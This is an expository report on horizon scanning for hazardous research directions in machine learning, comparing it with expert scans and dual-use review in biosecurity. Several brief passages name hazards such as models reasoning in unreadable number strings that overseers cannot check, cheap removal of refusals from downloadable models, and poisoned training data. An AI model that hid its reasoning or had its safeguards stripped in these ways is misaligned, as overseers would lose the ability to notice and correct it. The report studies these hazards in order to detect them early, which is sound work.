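# Horizon Scanning for Hazardous Research Directions in Machine Learning

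## What would a scan look for, and how much is there to read?

Horizon scanning is the organised search for early signs of important developments that few people have noticed yet. It came out of futures studies, the systematic academic study of what may lie ahead. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, describe yearly scans by conservation scientists for new threats to wildlife, and scans by forestry services, health agencies and the government of Singapore. The purpose is to reduce surprises, so that people hear of a threat while it is small and have longer to decide what to do about it.

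The same kind of search could cover machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. It would look for research whose results would make serious harm easier or AI systems harder to oversee. Much of the material to search is public. Researchers commonly post their papers as preprints, before peer review, on arXiv, a free online repository whose volunteer moderators check that submissions are scholarly and on topic but do not referee them. Whether anyone could find the dangerous lines of work there depends on what they are looking for and how many papers they would have to search.

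Scanners collect weak signals, which are early, ambiguous signs that may or may not become important. Wintle and colleagues give the example of a tweet about a Tasmanian devil with a tumour on its face. One such tweet proves very little, but it could be the first in a series that points to a new disease. In machine learning, a weak signal might be a short workshop paper reporting that a model behaved oddly under a new training method. Collecting weak signals conflicts somewhat with the idea that policy should rest on solid evidence, because scanners deliberately look for things that don't have it yet.

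In exploratory scanning, people search widely for the first signals of something new. In issue-centred scanning, they start with a particular issue and look for further signals that it is or isn't emerging. Issue-centred scanning is much easier to do with a search engine because the searcher knows which words to type. An exploratory scanner doesn't, and the people who start a new line of work may not have settled on a name for it.

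Nobody can study every signal closely, so a scan of any size needs triage, a quick sort that picks out the papers most likely to matter. Those papers get a flag, which means only that they need expert attention. Most flagged papers would presumably turn out to be harmless, just as most women recalled after a screening mammogram do not have cancer.

### Papers, directions and models

A research direction is a group of papers that pursue the same method or aim. It is easy to confuse hazardous papers, directions and models, and people who do so when scanning will look in the wrong place.

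Many language models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and developers can read those words for signs of trouble. Suppose a research group shows that a small model solves puzzles faster when it passes strings of numbers to itself instead of words. The paper is harmless because the model is tiny and only solves puzzles. Then twenty other groups extend the method to larger models and harder tasks. The research direction is now hazardous, even though no single paper did any damage, because if it succeeds, overseers will lose reasoning they used to be able to read. Eventually a company releases a powerful model that reasons this way. Experts can test that model directly, but by then most of the time in which a warning would have helped has passed.

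A single paper may be hazardous even though the field around it is benign, for example because its appendix contains a working attack. A model can also be hazardous without any new research, if someone applies a well-known method to more data or to worse data.

A scan would look for hazardous research directions because they offer early warning. They are much harder to judge than papers or models, which experts can read or run, because experts have to guess at papers that nobody has written yet. In this report, a research direction is hazardous if its success would make serious harm easier or AI systems harder to oversee. The definition leaves out researchers' intent because many people who publish attacks on AI systems do so to get the weaknesses fixed.

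### What counts as a hazard

Some research makes misuse easier. One example is a cheap method for removing the refusals from a model that anyone can download, so that it answers requests its developers trained it to turn down. The model's abilities stay the same, but more people can misuse them.

Other research, like the number-string reasoning above, makes AI systems harder to oversee. The harm would come from developers failing to notice that a system was doing something they did not want, so it would not require a criminal.

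A scan might also look for research that speeds up dangerous capabilities, such as a training method that makes AI agents much better at finding exploitable flaws in software. People disagree about whether this should count. The argument for counting it is that the other hazards depend on capabilities, since an ability that does not exist cannot be misused and needs no oversight. But nearly everyone in machine learning is trying to make systems more capable, so a scan that counted all such work would flag too many people to be useful. The same agent also lets software maintainers patch flaws before attackers exploit them. And if another group would have published the method three months later anyway, it is unclear how much danger the first group added.

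A possible compromise is to count capability research only when it aims at a specific dangerous ability, such as breaking into networks, and to leave out general improvements. This could miss hazardous work, because a model that gets better at long programming tasks will probably get better at break-ins too, even if nobody aimed for that. A narrow scope may still be more practical. Wintle and colleagues report that a US Forest Service project began by scanning for issues in "natural resources and the environment", found in preliminary scanning that this was too broad, and narrowed it to forests. "Anything that makes AI more powerful" seems too broad for the same reason.

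### How much there is to read

Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They roughly doubled again in the next two, reaching 40,363 in September 2026, then a record. These are arXiv's own figures, from *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), which announced new limits on submitters. The September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five submissions.

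Those totals cover physics, mathematics and everything else on arXiv. Growth has been much faster in cs.AI, arXiv's category for artificial intelligence. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the new limits, says cs.AI grew more than sixfold in two years while other categories doubled. Gault (2026), reporting for the news site 404 Media, applies the sixfold figure to all of computer science. Avasthi's narrower claim is more believable, because Gault's can't be right unless other fields shrank or computer science made up less than a fifth of arXiv in September 2024, when it was already the largest field there.

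Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month, with no more than three active at a time. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. Submissions still reached another record in October, at 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is a short trial, but the cap may not reduce submissions much because, as Avasthi points out, it counts only the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns.

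How many people would it take just to skim all this? Assume one minute per abstract and a working month of 160 hours.

| What the team skims | Papers | Hours | Full-time readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of arXiv, October 2026 | 42,152 | 703 | 4.4 |
| All of arXiv, September 2026 | 40,363 | 673 | 4.2 |
| Computer science, part of January 2026 | 10,471 | 175 | 1.1 |
| cs.AI, July 2026 | 4,580 | 76 | 0.5 |

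The two smaller counts come from arXiv's listing pages, *Authors and titles for January 2026* (2026) and *Authors and titles for July 2026* (2026). They are best read as minimums, because the January count was taken before the month ended and both predate the September surge.

Four people is too few, because nobody can skim an abstract a minute for eight hours a day and stay alert. At two minutes per abstract and four hours of skimming a day, September needs about 17 people. If two people read every abstract independently, so that a paper isn't missed because one reader was tired, it needs about 34. That is a large staff, but many governments and companies could pay for it.

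The papers that skimmers flag also need a closer reading by specialists, who are harder to find than skimmers. If skimmers flag one paper in twenty and each takes a specialist half an hour, that makes about 2,000 papers and 1,000 hours a month, or a little over six more full-time people. If submissions double again in two years, the scan will need twice as many skimmers and specialists.

If the team read only cs.AI, it would miss a lot. Papers on machine learning are spread over several categories, including ones for language, vision and security, and an author who has found a new way to attack a model may well file the paper under security. The categories sort papers by academic subject, which is a poor guide to hazard. The July 2026 listing for cs.AI, for example, opens with a paper on how to govern people's changing preferences and another on the computation of morality.

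### What arXiv does not show

A team that read everything on arXiv would still see only part of the research. Wintle and colleagues note that scanning online material has general limits. Someone has to post the material first, which may take a while, and some of it is behind paywalls, on internal networks, or withheld for commercial or political reasons. All of these limits apply to machine learning, especially commercial secrecy, because a company that finds a better way to train its models has a strong incentive not to disclose it. A laboratory could pursue a hazardous direction for a year without any public sign of it until a product appears.

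A scan of papers would also miss code and models released without one. For example, someone can post a program that removes a model's refusals, or the altered model itself, on a file-sharing site. These releases may matter most for misuse, since running a program is easier than following a paper. Even when there is a paper, the hazardous detail may be in the code or an appendix, where a person skimming abstracts will not see it.

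Researchers also publish results outside arXiv. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, as Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. One person posting two papers a month to arXiv would need thirty years to post that many. Nobody needs to flag these manuscripts as dangerous, but they show how much an AI laboratory can now publish in a day through its own channels. A scan that watched only arXiv would have missed an important sign of what unreleased models can do.

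Recent changes at arXiv make it a less complete source for a scan. In late 2025 it stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already been peer reviewed. This makes scanning harder, because reviews can show that scattered papers have become a research direction. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors who submit unchecked output from a language model now risk a year's suspension. Their work from that year may appear elsewhere or not at all. The flood of weak papers also causes delays. Gault quotes Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that good papers can wait "days or weeks". Avasthi worries that the cap will lead scientists to hold back negative results, small changes of method and other unfinished work. If so, a scan would lose some of its best weak signals, but also some of the thin, AI-written papers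 that the cap was meant to stop. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

### How to tell whether a scan works

Suppose a month's reading consists of 1,000 papers, and 10 of them belong to hazardous directions. The base rate, meaning the share of such papers before any screening, is 1%. A program flags 40 papers, including 8 of the 10 that belong to hazardous directions.

Precision is the share of flagged papers that are hazardous, here 8 out of 40, or 20%. Recall is the share of hazardous papers that are flagged, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The experts receive 32 false alarms, which would be well over a thousand a month at arXiv's scale, and the scan misses 2 hazardous papers.

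Accuracy is a poor measure of this program's performance. It sorted 966 of the 1,000 papers correctly, or 96.6%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99%, because only 1% of the papers are hazardous. That base rate also depends on the definition of hazardous. If the definition covered every paper that makes AI more capable, the base rate might rise to well over half, and precision would be high but the flags would be uninformative.

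Recall is harder to measure than precision. Experts can work out precision by reading only the 40 flagged papers, but recall also depends on the 2 that the program missed, and learning about those means reading at least a good sample of the other 960.

Recall also depends on whether one counts papers or directions. Suppose the 10 hazardous papers belong to two directions, 8 in one and 2 in the other, and the program flagged the 8. It found 80% of the papers but only one of the two directions. A program that flagged one paper from each direction would find only 20% of the papers but both directions. The second program is clearly better for early warning, provided that an expert who sees a flagged paper looks for related ones.

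Finally, lead time is the time between a warning and the harm or wide adoption it warned of. If experts warn about a method in January and a free tool that uses it spreads in October, the lead time is nine months. If they had waited until April for more papers, they would have been more certain, but the lead time would have been six months. Lead time can be measured only afterwards, and people who act on a warning may prevent the event needed to measure it.

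## How do biosecurity experts scan for emerging dangers?

Biosecurity experts try to stop dangerous organisms and toxins from spreading, whether by accident or on purpose. They have more research to watch than anyone can read, so in their best-documented scans, the organisers ask a few dozen specialists what they have noticed, have them debate it, and count their votes.

The voting rules are based on the Delphi method, in which experts give their judgements anonymously, hear what the rest of the group thinks, and then judge again. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous professor. Biosecurity scans use a newer, related method called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Participants discuss the issues openly but score them in private, and nobody presses them to agree.

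### The steps of a scan

*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure in full. Six experts recruited a group of 38 from fields such as plant science, medicine, industry and biosecurity. About half had taken part in an earlier scan. Each participant submitted two to five issues that seemed new, plausible and likely to matter a great deal.

An issue has to be the right size. For the earlier scan, reported in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017), participants received an example at five levels of detail. "Dual-use research", which can be used for good or harm, was too broad. Broad topics tend to score well, but most people know them already and they are too vague to act on. A single symposium about pausing certain risky virus experiments was too narrow, while the changing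 regulation of those experiments was about right. In machine learning, the right size would be roughly a research direction, since "AI safety" is too broad and one paper is too narrow.

The organisers merge duplicates, remove the names and send everyone the full list. Each participant then scores every issue (from 0 to 1,000 in the 2020 scan) and notes whether they had heard of it before. The score combines plausibility, novelty and impact. Kemp and colleagues considered asking for three separate scores but thought the extra work would add little. The drawback of a single score is that a low one could mean either that the issue is implausible or that it is already well known.

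About half the issues go through to a short list. Participants then look into a few that they did not propose, so that each issue is checked by at least two people with no stake in it. In the 2017 scan, participants could also rescue issues that were about to be dropped, and they rescued two.

The experts then meet for a workshop. In 2020 they discussed each issue for about ten minutes, and the person who had proposed it waited until three others had spoken. Everyone then scored the issues again in private, and the top 20 made the final list. Kemp and colleagues published the list grouped by how soon each issue might matter. They did not rank the issues because a ranking would have suggested more precision than the scores had.

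The workshop changed the result a great deal. Of the final 20 issues, 11 had been outside the top 20 in the first vote, including four of the final top five. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that deliberation was effective. The shift does suggest that people changed their minds, but it doesn't show that their judgments improved. Some of it may also be due to attendance, since only 25 of the 38 participants came to the workshop.

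### Why organisers do not average the raw scores

Some people use the whole of a scoring scale and others stay near the middle. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe score four issues for a scan of machine learning:

| Issue | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average score | Average rank | Average z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable reasoning | 520 | 610 | 100 | 410 | 1.7 | 0.69 |
| Removing refusals | 500 | 590 | 300 | 463 | 2.0 | 0.23 |
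| Poisoned training data | 480 | 560 | 950 | 663 | 2.7 | 0.02 |
| Voice cloning | 460 | 570 | 50 | 360 | 3.7 | −0.94 |

Poisoned training data has by far the highest average score, although Ana ranked it third and Ben ranked it last. Chloe's scores almost entirely determined the result because they span 900 points, while Ana's span 60 and Ben's span 50.

Converting each person's scores to ranks, where 1 is their top choice, gives the three scorers equal influence. Poisoned training data is ranked 3 by Ana, 4 by Ben and 1 by Chloe, which averages 2.7 and puts it third. Unreadable reasoning, the top choice of both Ana and Ben, comes first with 1.7. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* (Sutherland, Aveling and colleagues, 2014) used average ranks in this way to help cut 81 issues to 43 and then to 15.

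Ranks ignore how strongly people feel. Chloe's 950 would have counted for exactly as much if it had been 301, and perhaps she scored it so high because she had read something that the others hadn't. The two bioengineering scans used z-scores instead, which keep some of this information. To get a z-score, the organisers take a person's score for an issue, subtract that person's average score, and divide by that person's standard deviation, a measure of how widely their scores are spread:

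z = (score − person's average) ÷ person's standard deviation

Chloe's average is 350 and her standard deviation is about 359, so her 950 becomes (950 − 350) ÷ 359, or 1.67. Ana's average is 490 and her standard deviation is about 22, so her 520 becomes 1.34. In this example, z-scores give the same order as ranks but put poisoned training data much closer to second place. That seems better when scanning for weak signals, because the first person to notice something will usually be outnumbered.

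### What became of the issues

The 2017 scan had 27 participants, all based in the UK or the US, who narrowed 70 issues to 34 and then to 20. The 2020 scan had 38 participants from six continents, who narrowed 83 issues to 41 and then to 20.

Kemp and colleagues reviewed some of the issues on the 2017 list. The earlier panel had expected human genome editing to matter within five years, and it did when the researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose genomes he had edited. The prediction was not very early, since scientists were already editing human embryos in the laboratory when the list came out. The panel had also listed more efficient photosynthesis in crops, and in a 2018 study engineered plants produced about 20% more biomass in the field.

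The panel did worse on the timing of "platform technologies" for pandemics, which let developers adapt one vaccine design to a new disease. It expected these to matter in more than ten years, but by May 2020, less than three years after the list came out, many of the COVID-19 vaccine candidates in testing used them. Nobody could have known when a pandemic would start, but a government that relied on the panel's date would have started preparing too late. Kemp and colleagues discuss only a few of the 20 issues, so their review doesn't show how accurate the whole list was.

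For machine learning, the most interesting case is protein design, which the 2020 panel expected to matter within five years. Designing a protein to do a particular job had been slow, but the panel thought machine learning, which was getting much better at predicting a protein's structure, could speed it up. The panel also warned that people might use the same methods to make toxins more easily or to create agents deadlier than any that exist.

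The first part of that forecast has held up well. For *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, Teran drew on interviews with 21 experts on behalf of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. AlphaFold 3, a structure predictor from Google DeepMind, can now reliably model how proteins fit together with other molecules. Boltz-1, an open-source rival with comparable abilities, came out six months later, and its developers used a quarter of the computing power to train it. Protein design tools were still improving in May 2026, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026).

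Other parts of the forecast have not come true so far. The 2020 panel imagined catalysts for any organic reaction a chemist might want, but Teran reports that enzymes designed by a model from plain-language requests do not always work and are often less efficient than natural ones. Teran describes ways to misuse protein design but no actual attack, so the warning about weapons remains untested.

Legislators have moved more slowly than the technology. One natural safeguard is to require companies that sell custom DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences, because someone who designs a harmful protein usually needs DNA to make it. NTI describes a spring 2026 bill as the first serious bipartisan attempt in the US to require such checks. The bill came more than six years after the panel met in October 2019.

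### The World Health Organization's scan

In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) published a scan of dual-use research of concern (DURC), which is life-science research that can reasonably be expected to produce knowledge that could be used directly to cause serious harm. Luke Kemp, who had led the 2020 scan, prepared the report. The experts looked two decades ahead and chose 15 priorities, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. They considered whole fields of science, unlike the committees that review individual experiments.

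*Dual-use research of concern guidelines* (Sett, 2024), written for a network of virus collections, summarises some of the priorities. The experts expected risks within five years from cloud laboratories, where customers order experiments remotely, and from platforms for making synthetic genomes. They expected computational methods, including deep learning, to pose a higher risk in about ten years.

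Some of that risk arrived much sooner. Teran reports that by late 2025, about four years after the scan, language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had outscored human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of expert-level questions about viruses. Several leading AI laboratories had also concluded that their models, without safeguards, might help a novice make a biological weapon. The experts in the scan may have been thinking of specialised biological software rather than chatbots, so it is hard to say how wrong they were. Still, a WHO member state that put off work on AI until around 2031 would have been badly unprepared.

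### How often are the panels right?

The best measured record of horizon scanning comes from conservation. In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) reviewed the 15 issues that their first scan had identified in 2009. Five of them, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects, and three had not emerged. If moderate effects count as a success, the panel was right about 11 of 15 issues, or 73%.

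The reviewers wrote a short review of each topic, counted its mentions in scientific papers and news media over time, and used Delphi-style scoring to judge how much it had grown in importance. The counts are fairly objective, but the scoring is less so because eight of the nine reviewers had been on the panel for the 2014 scan in the same series and were largely assessing their own work.

Surveys also provide good evidence that the warnings came early. Wintle and colleagues describe surveys of global conservation organisations in 2010 and 2018. In the first, 77% of organisations had not heard of microplastics as an issue and 54% had not heard of synthetic meat. A list that included microplastics at that time would have given the organisations unaware of them useful lead time.

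The review does not show how many important issues the panel missed. In the terms used for screening papers, 73% is a kind of precision, and recall is unknown. The review is consistent with the panel having caught half of the new issues that became important to conservation over the decade, if there were 22, or a tenth of them, if there were 110. Sutherland and colleagues suggested in 2014 that scanners could judge a series of scans by whether the share of missed issues was falling. Ten years later, Wintle and colleagues were still calling for research on missed issues.

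The review also has no comparison group, and a science journalist who picked 15 topics from 2009 magazines might also have had 11 successes. Kemp and colleagues cite early studies in which the IDEA protocol did well against prediction markets, where people bet on future events. This is encouraging, but the hard part of a scan is thinking of the questions, which a forecasting contest supplies.

Outsiders often have too little information to check a scan. In *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies*, Garcia Gonzalez-Moral, Fairweather and colleagues (2026) checked 17 reports from the UK's national centre for scanning health technology against a 35-item list. Fewer than half of the reports covered 20 of the items. Only 38% gave the search strategy, and none discussed how certain the evidence was. Without a search strategy, readers can't tell whether the scanners judged a missing issue unimportant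 or never looked where they might have found it.

Even an accurate list is useful only if someone acts on it. Sutherland and colleagues give the example of "sterile farming", the practice of clearing plants and animals from around crops to keep food free of germs. Their 2012 scan named the practice, and the scan and later research helped make US food-safety regulators aware that it could harm ecosystems. Such examples are hard to find because, as Wintle and colleagues point out, policy documents rarely include the sources of their ideas.

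### Would this work for machine learning?

A panel can judge only the issues that somebody has noticed. The 2020 panel started with 83 issues, but arXiv receives tens of thousands of papers a month, so a machine-learning panel would depend heavily on what its members happened to read. Organisers can ask more people for ideas, as Sutherland and colleagues did in 2014, when at least 369 people contributed. But the method seems better suited to judging research directions than to finding them, and it would probably need software or people skimming papers to supply candidates.

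Expert scans are also slow. The conservation scans are yearly, and Kemp and colleagues planned to repeat theirs every three years. Their short list went out in September 2019 and the paper appeared in May 2020, so the work took more than eight months, not counting the first round. Suppose a yearly scan of machine learning takes nine months from the deadline for submitting issues to publication. A new method that appeared the day after the deadline would wait a year for the next round and nine more months for publication. By the time the warning came out, 21 months after the method appeared, the method could be in every major AI product.

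Most of that delay is avoidable. Discussing 41 issues for ten minutes each takes just under seven hours. Experts held their discussion for a separate scan of health technology, WHO's *Emerging trends and technologies* (2022), online in about two weeks. NTI scans the overlap of AI and biology every six months with 10 to 20 experts. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scans* explains that new capabilities often appear in model releases, preprints and product launches before they reach peer-reviewed journals.

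A machine-learning panel could probably meet every three months if its members kept attending, but they may not, since panels lose people even within a single scan. Kemp and colleagues lost 13 of 38 participants before the workshop, and only 16 of the 29 experts in the 2022 WHO scan stayed for the later stages.

The choice of participants matters too. The 2020 list differed substantially from the 2017 list, and Kemp and colleagues think the reasons include new participants, a wider definition of bioengineering, and three years of new research. Separating these effects would require running two panels on the same field at the same time. The wider definition clearly mattered, because it let the 2020 panel include electronic probes that fuse with neurons, whereas the 2017 panel had voted to drop brain–machine interfaces as outside its subject.

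Kemp and colleagues say their panel had too few people from industry. This would be a bigger problem in machine learning, where companies do much of the important work in private. Employees who know about a hazardous direction may not be free to mention it, and those who are free may own shares that would lose value if the panel flagged it. WHO made its experts declare their interests, which helps with financial conflicts but doesn't free employees to discuss confidential work.

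Panels also tend to favour issues they already know. Wintle and colleagues report this from their own experience of running scans, and the 2020 figures support them. On average, 70% of participants had already heard of an issue, and the figure for the final list was almost the same, at 69%. An issue that most specialists know may still be new to a minister, so including it can be useful. But the 2022 WHO list includes pandemic preparedness, vaccine distribution and telemedicine, all of which health ministers already knew about when the experts settled the list, about a year into the COVID-19 pandemic.

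Kemp and colleagues tried to counter the drift by secretly asking two participants to act as devil's advocates and propose more speculative issues. These two supplied four of the final 20 issues, far more than their share. Their issues were only slightly less familiar than the others. 68% of participants had heard of them, though the figure falls to 61% without two well-known ones. The result is promising for a method that takes so little effort, but it rests on two people in one scan.

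Averaging scores may make the drift worse. If only one of the 38 members of a machine-learning panel has read the three relevant workshop papers, most of the others will probably give the issue a middling score, and it will drop out before anyone discusses it. The 2017 rule that let participants rescue an issue from elimination would help, and each extra issue would take only about ten minutes of the workshop.

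## How does biology catch a dangerous experiment, and what has it missed?

Expert panels meet every few months at best, but scientists propose new experiments every day. Biology mostly uses triggers to decide which experiments need a closer look. A trigger is a written description of an organism or kind of experiment, and any project that matches it gets extra review from the funder, the researcher's institution or a journal. An official who knows little virology can still notice that a proposal names a listed virus and pass it to someone who knows more.

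### Twenty years of lists

In 2004 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. It named seven types of experiment that deserved review, such as making a vaccine ineffective or making a pathogen spread more easily. It also called for an expert committee. *Dual-Use Quickscan* (Vennis, Schaap and colleagues, 2021) credits the report with the creation of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2005. The board could give advice but could not stop an experiment.

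The first US policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC) followed in March 2012. It listed 15 agents and toxins, including Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, and seven effects, such as resistance to treatment. A project needed review only if it used a listed agent and might produce a listed effect. At first, government funders were responsible for the review. A 2014 policy extended this responsibility to universities, and guidance in 2017 added a separate review for work expected to make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic.

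In May 2024 the government merged these rules into one policy with a much longer list of agents, to take effect a year later. The day before the policy took effect, President Trump signed an executive order that halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain-of-function research gives an organism new properties, and the order targeted properties that make it more harmful. The order also gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but they took more than 14 months.

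The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement, its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on 20 July 2026. The policy only partly makes the shift it claims, from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. It drops the list of agents and applies to any organism or toxin that can harm people, animals, plants or the environment, but it still lists seven outcomes, which are nearly the same as the seven effects of 2012.

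The consequences of a match have changed more. In 2012 a match led to a review. Now, research gets no federal money if it has "a substantial risk" of one of the seven outcomes and could do serious harm to society. If it only "could potentially" have such an outcome, an independent board reviews it. Under the policy, experts should see a "non-trivial likelihood" of the outcome, but it gives no number for that or for "a substantial risk". Two experts who both estimate the chance at 5% could disagree about whether the government must refuse to fund the project or may review it.

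Federal agencies must also write their own detailed instructions, and the policy gives them 120 days in one place and 180 in another. The 120-day deadline fell on 17 November 2026. According to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, projects that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had already identified as possibly dangerous remained paused that month while NIH worked on its requirements.

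### How a project moves through review

Suppose a Dutch laboratory finds an unfamiliar virus in bats and wants to know whether it could infect farm animals. The team might start with the Dual-Use Quickscan, a free web questionnaire from the Netherlands Biosecurity Office. Its 15 questions cover the organism, the knowledge the work will produce and the consequences of misuse. One is whether the research is likely to change the range of species the organism can infect. The team can answer yes, no or unknown.

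This team would probably answer "unknown" several times. Vennis and colleagues, who developed the tool, advise anyone with at least one "yes" or "unknown" to talk to a biorisk adviser, such as the institution's biological safety officer. If the adviser sees a real problem, the adviser and the researcher write a plan to reduce the risk, and a committee at the institution takes the cases they can't settle. Fifteen "no" answers mean misuse is unlikely but still possible, so researchers should repeat the questionnaire when they apply for a grant, change the project, get an unforeseen result or prepare to publish.

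The questionnaire is anonymous, and the answers stay on the user's own computer. This presumably makes people more candid, but it also means nobody can use the answers to measure the tool's precision or recall.

If the team applies to a charitable foundation, the foundation might use NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks*, published in January 2026. It tells funders to judge scientific merit first and to check only the shortlisted proposals for danger, so that they don't spend time on work they wouldn't fund anyway. A rapid screen then asks whether the proposal involves any of these:

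- a pathogen known to be capable of causing an epidemic or pandemic
- a change that people could reasonably expect to make an organism capable of large-scale harm
- an organism whose ability to spread widely or cause severe harm is unknown

If every answer is no, the usual safety rules are enough. The bat virus meets the last description, so the funder moves on to a detailed assessment of how much harm an accident or deliberate misuse could do and how likely that harm is. The likelihood depends on things like the planned procedures, the safety staff and the institution's record.

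NTI says that research which could cause widespread harm should go ahead only if it meets four requirements. The researchers must show that they would work safely and securely, and that they have taken measures to minimise the remaining risk. They must give good assurance of substantial public health benefits in the near term, with a plausible plan to share them fairly. They must also show that no safer research could achieve the same public health goals. Under this last requirement, the funder should turn down the bat team's infection experiments if the team could learn enough by comparing the virus's genome with those of its known relatives.

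If a proposal passes, the funder still checks the laboratory's safety standards, asks how the team will handle sensitive results before publication, and requires a plan to pause work and notify the funder if something serious and unexpected turns up.

A US laboratory that wanted federal money for the same project would face more formal steps. The lead scientist must state in writing whether the work meets the government's definitions. If it might, a committee of at least five people at the institution helps assess the risks and benefits, and the independent board then has about 90 days to make a recommendation. This process depends on scientists reporting their own work honestly. The board may therefore audit up to 25% of the statements that a project is not a concern, and a scientist who makes a false one can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

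### Mousepox: a surprise in the results

Ron Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Australia were looking for a way to control plagues of mice. They modified mousepox, a virus that infects mice but not people, and found that the new version killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the worry was that someone could make smallpox resistant to its vaccine in a similar way.

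Australian government authorities sponsored, reviewed and approved the experiment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*. The danger became apparent only when the results came in. The researchers contacted members of the then-small biodefence community, the authorities approved publication, and the paper came out in 2001. Lewis, Millett, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, report that the government thought publication was safer largely because another group might make the same kind of change to a contagious virus without realising what it could do.

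Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, two other virologists in Australia, argued that year that earlier research had made the result predictable. If they were right, a reviewer who asked "could this defeat a vaccine?" might have caught the problem before the experiment. The National Research Council included that question in its list three years later. By then policymakers were paying attention, partly because of this paper and partly because someone had mailed anthrax to US senators and journalists later in 2001. *Dual-use decision making* reports that those letters infected 22 people and killed five.

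The 2012 policy would still have missed the experiment, because mousepox was not one of its 15 agents. NTI's rapid screen would probably miss it too. Mousepox is a well-studied mouse virus, and the team did not expect to make it more dangerous, so a funder could answer no to every question, stop there, and never reach the step that requires a plan for unexpected findings. This seems like a mistake, since a project that looks harmless can produce a dangerous surprise.

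The Quickscan handles this better, because researchers are meant to go through its questions again after an unforeseen result. The 2026 US policy does too. Scientists must immediately halt work that may meet the definition of dangerous research and report it within 24 hours.

### Bird flu: a warning at the journal's door

Undark's *Should We Make Viruses More Dangerous* (2025) recounts how Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately modified H5N1 bird flu in 2011. Their modified viruses could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The two teams wanted to know whether it could become able to spread more easily.

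It was clear before there were any results that this research might be dangerous, because it was about transmission, and seven years earlier the National Research Council had listed experiments that make pathogens spread more easily as a concern. But the government didn't ask its biosecurity board for advice until the autumn of 2011, after NIH had funded both teams and they had submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

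In December the board recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The next month, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which lasted about a year. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing the papers in full. The board reviewed revised versions in March and changed its mind, unanimously about Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 about Fouchier's. Both papers were out by the end of June.

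The board had few good options by the time anyone consulted it. The viruses existed, Fouchier had talked about his results at a conference, and the journals' reviewers had read the manuscripts. Vennis and colleagues cite this case and the later synthesis of horsepox virus as examples of authorities discussing the danger at the very end of the research.

The government released its first DURC policy in March 2012, the same week the board changed its mind. If the policy had existed when the two teams applied for their grants, their proposals would have matched both lists. Reviewers could have asked for a safer design or rejected the experiments before anyone made the viruses.

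### Mirror bacteria: a warning years ahead

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but life mostly uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the microbes that normally keep bacteria in check. They thought building one would take at least ten years.

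The authors included people with a stake in the research. One of them, Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. The group recommended that nobody try to create mirror organisms, and that funders refuse to support attempts, unless strong evidence emerged that the organisms would be safe. It did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines.

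A list of agents could not have produced this warning, because no mirror organism existed to put on it. Reviewing projects one at a time would probably have missed the danger too, because a laboratory that makes one mirror protein does no harm. Mirror life is a hazardous research direction, and the people who spotted it were doing something close to horizon scanning.

In 2025 scientists discussed the warning at conferences in Paris and Manchester, and the US National Academies studied mirror life. A footnote in the July 2026 US policy added the creation of mirror organisms to the policy's banned outcomes. That was 19 months after the warning, which is quick for a danger at least ten years away, but the ban applies only to federal funding. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute over the policy, no government has banned mirror life by law, and scientists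 disagree about whether a ban is justified yet.

The table applies the two lists in the 2012 policy to all three cases.

| | Mousepox | H5N1 | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the organism on the list of agents? | No | Yes | No |
| Did the researchers' aim match a listed effect? | No | Yes | Unclear |
| When did people raise the alarm? | After the result | Before publication | At least ten years before anyone could build one |
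| What could still be done? | Publish or withhold | Publish, edit or withhold | Stop work before the hazard exists |

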